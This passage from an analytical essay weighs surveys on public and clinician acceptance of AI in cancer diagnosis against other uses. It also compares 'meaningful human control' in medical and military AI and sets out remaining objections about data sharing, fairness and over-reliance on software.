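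Across these studies, people clearly prefer AI that assists a clinician to AI that works autonomously. It is less clear how strongly they would hold to that preference as patients, because most of them were answering questions about imagined care. A patient choosing between waiting weeks for a dermatologist and getting an immediate all-clear from DERM, the skin-lesion software, might decide differently from someone answering a survey.

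### Other explanations

Patients bear the risk of an error in a cancer scan, but the scan is also meant to help them, which may make the risk easier to accept. Yet facial recognition in policing scored nearly as high, although the people scanned usually gain nothing directly. Who bears the risk still seems to matter. In the UK survey, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. A use can be popular overall because most people expect its errors to fall on someone else. That explanation doesn't fit cancer scans, which almost anyone might need.

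Doctors can check many results against tissue, which is a good reason for them to accept software that flags suspicious findings. No survey described here tested whether this ability to check results also influences the public. In the UK survey, fewer participants worried about understanding how the software reached its result for cancer scans (41%) than for loans or welfare benefits (54% each). This could be because they expected a biopsy to settle the diagnosis, or because they trusted doctors more than banks or officials.

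Acceptance of AI seems to depend more on the kind of task than on how narrow it is. In the American surveys, people liked the cervical test more than medical AI in general, which may mean that narrow tasks seem safer. But in the British results, mental health chatbots scored −0.56 and general-purpose chatbots scored 0.38, even though the mental health chatbots have a narrower purpose. People may be comfortable with software that analyses an image and much less comfortable with software that replaces a conversation.

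Existing safeguards, such as licensing and clinical trials, probably reassure people in a general way. In the UK survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Few can have had particular approvals or trials in mind, though. Lewis and colleagues found that 43% of respondents were not at all aware that anyone was developing AI for pathology, and only 10% were moderately or extremely aware. Many respondents also asked for more evidence that the software works. They may have trusted hospitals to use only tested software, which would make it more important for hospitals to do so.

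The shortage of specialists may also make people more willing to accept software they already consider suitable, but it does not seem to persuade them that the software is suitable. In the pathology survey, 80% of respondents expected AI to make the NHS more efficient or save it money, and 75% expected it to free staff for other work. Mental health services are short of staff too, and half of the UK survey's participants thought chatbots would provide faster support, but chatbots were still not popular.

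The expected benefit may explain much of the difference. In the UK survey, 85% of participants thought that AI could help to detect cancer earlier, whereas no more than 52% selected any one benefit of AI in welfare assessment. Lewis and colleagues also found that only 330 of the 1,518 respondents (22%) supported AI both alone and with a pathologist, for cancer and for biomarkers. Respondents were more likely to give this support if they expected AI to improve care, and the odds fell by about 20% for each additional risk they identified. These are associations, so people who already liked the idea of AI may have been readier to see its benefits.

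### What clinicians accept

Patients' trust depends partly on whether clinicians endorse the software, so clinicians' attitudes matter too. The available evidence is more about their experience with particular products than their general opinions. Cancer-imaging specialists valued being able to contest their software's results, and American radiologists using software to look for lung clots rejected fewer of its positive results over time.

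These clinicians kept control of the diagnosis, which may have made the software easier for them to accept. Their use of it does not show that they would accept software that cleared patients without them. Routine use also does not always mean enthusiasm, since a department may choose the product and expect its staff to use it.

### The comparison with military AI

Hillis and Payne (2024) compare medical and military uses of AI in *Health AI needs meaningful human involvement*, published in *Nature Medicine*. In both fields, someone has to decide how much risk to life is acceptable, who is responsible and how much autonomy the software should have. Hillis and Payne warn that using AI on a large scale will often conflict with human oversight. The Norwegian plan to let software read mammograms first is an example.

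The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* explains it as the idea that people should remain in control of important decisions and morally responsible for them. It draws on the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because the person's presence reveals little about how much control they exercise or what information they have. *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*, by McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, describes the requirement as a meaningful human contribution to decisions and outcomes.

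The four conditions that Duke Health lists, including time and authority to challenge the software, make the clinician's role fairly concrete. Governments have been less specific about human control of weapons. According to *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, US policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The paper also quotes a United Nations expert group that agreed that the human element was important but wanted clarification of the type and degree of involvement required.

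Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), considers most proposals for human involvement too vague. According to PRIO's summary, she argues that policymakers need to distinguish its purposes, types and targets. Hospitals could use the same distinction. A radiologist who reads each scan to catch missed tumours does a different job from a manager who audits the software each month, although a hospital might call both "human oversight".

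Military writers have names for some of these arrangements. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* distinguishes systems with a person "in the loop", who exercises control, systems with a person "on the loop", who supervises, and systems "off the loop", with no person involved. Most tumour characterisation software has a person in the loop. A service that lets DERM discharge patients is closer to having a person on the loop, because staff monitor DERM's performance. However, staff may not discover a wrong discharge in time to help that patient, so their supervision protects later patients better.

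Some military writers put less faith in the person who makes the final decision. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that people exercise control mainly when they design a system, and that oversight during use cannot reliably make up for poor design. The mammography experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions gives this view some support. In cancer diagnosis, though, a biopsy or a second reader can still correct an error that both the software and the first clinician made.

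The comparison with weapons fails because the two uses of AI differ in purpose and consent. A doctor uses the software to help the person whose tissue it analyses, and that person can usually refuse the test. A weapon's operator intends to harm the target, and neither the target nor nearby civilians have agreed to the risk. The law of armed conflict also requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. *Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence* notes that some people argue this can depend on reading body language and therefore requires a human.

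Errors are also easier to prevent and study in tumour diagnosis than in war. A pathologist who doubts a result can order another stain before treatment begins, but nobody can reverse an attack that has killed someone. Military software may also face an enemy who tries to deceive it. Developers can test a cancer classifier on thousands of cases with known diagnoses, but would struggle to assemble a comparable set of battlefield decisions.

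These differences are good reasons to demand stricter control of weapons, but they do not show how the public compares the two uses. The UK survey had no question about weapons. Its closest example was facial recognition in policing, which most respondents viewed favourably, although it can also lead the state to use force against the wrong person.

### Objections that remain

A clinician's review does not address objections about who uses patients' data. In the pathology survey, 84% of respondents supported letting universities and other public bodies use their health data, with identifying details removed, to develop AI for cancer, but only 57% supported letting private companies do so. For images of their tissue, support was 87% for public bodies and 63% for private companies. Only 45% trusted companies not to use their health data for other purposes.

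The Ada Lovelace Institute found even wider concern when it asked about public services in general, with 83% of people concerned about public bodies sharing data with companies to train AI. The wording may explain some of the difference, because the institute did not mention cancer or tell people that the data would be anonymous. Lewis and colleagues explain that UK law allows researchers to use leftover tissue without explicit consent if they cannot identify the patient. Some patients in the review of cancer studies wanted hospitals to ask for consent anyway. A hospital that supplies slides to a company may therefore lose patients' trust even if it acts legally.

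People disagree about whether AI will make care fairer. In the UK survey, 32% of participants thought AI for cancer scans would reduce discrimination in health care, while 21% thought it might work less well for some groups and increase discrimination. The same software could make decisions more consistent between doctors and still miss more cancers in patients who were rare in its training data, as critics fear for people with dark skin. Average approval could hide this problem, because the patients most at risk may be a small minority.

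There is little evidence on how much people worry about jobs in cancer diagnosis. The UK survey did not include job losses in its list of concerns about cancer scans. It did include them for the seven other uses, and between 41% and 54% of participants selected them. Fear of job losses may be weaker in a field that is short of specialists, but the survey cannot confirm this. Patients in the review by Hilbers and colleagues were more concerned about losing contact with their doctors. They feared shorter appointments and fewer chances to ask questions, which could happen even if no doctor lost a job.

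Patients with advanced cancer may object for a different reason. Hilbers and colleagues suggest they might fear that a prognostic score would lead doctors to offer less treatment, whatever the patient wanted. Fewer than 5% of the patients in the review had cancer that had spread, so it can't show how common this fear is. A doctor who makes the final decision could put the patient's wishes first, but could also give the score too much weight.

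The most common worry in the UK survey was that doctors would rely too heavily on the software, which would weaken the safeguard that seems to make the arrangement acceptable. The *Lancet* viewpoint reproduced by Pakenham-Walsh criticises human review on similar grounds. Patients who accept the software because a doctor will check it are assuming that the doctor has the time and ability to find its mistakes. If a hospital allows only a few seconds for each case, those patients are not getting the arrangement they accepted.
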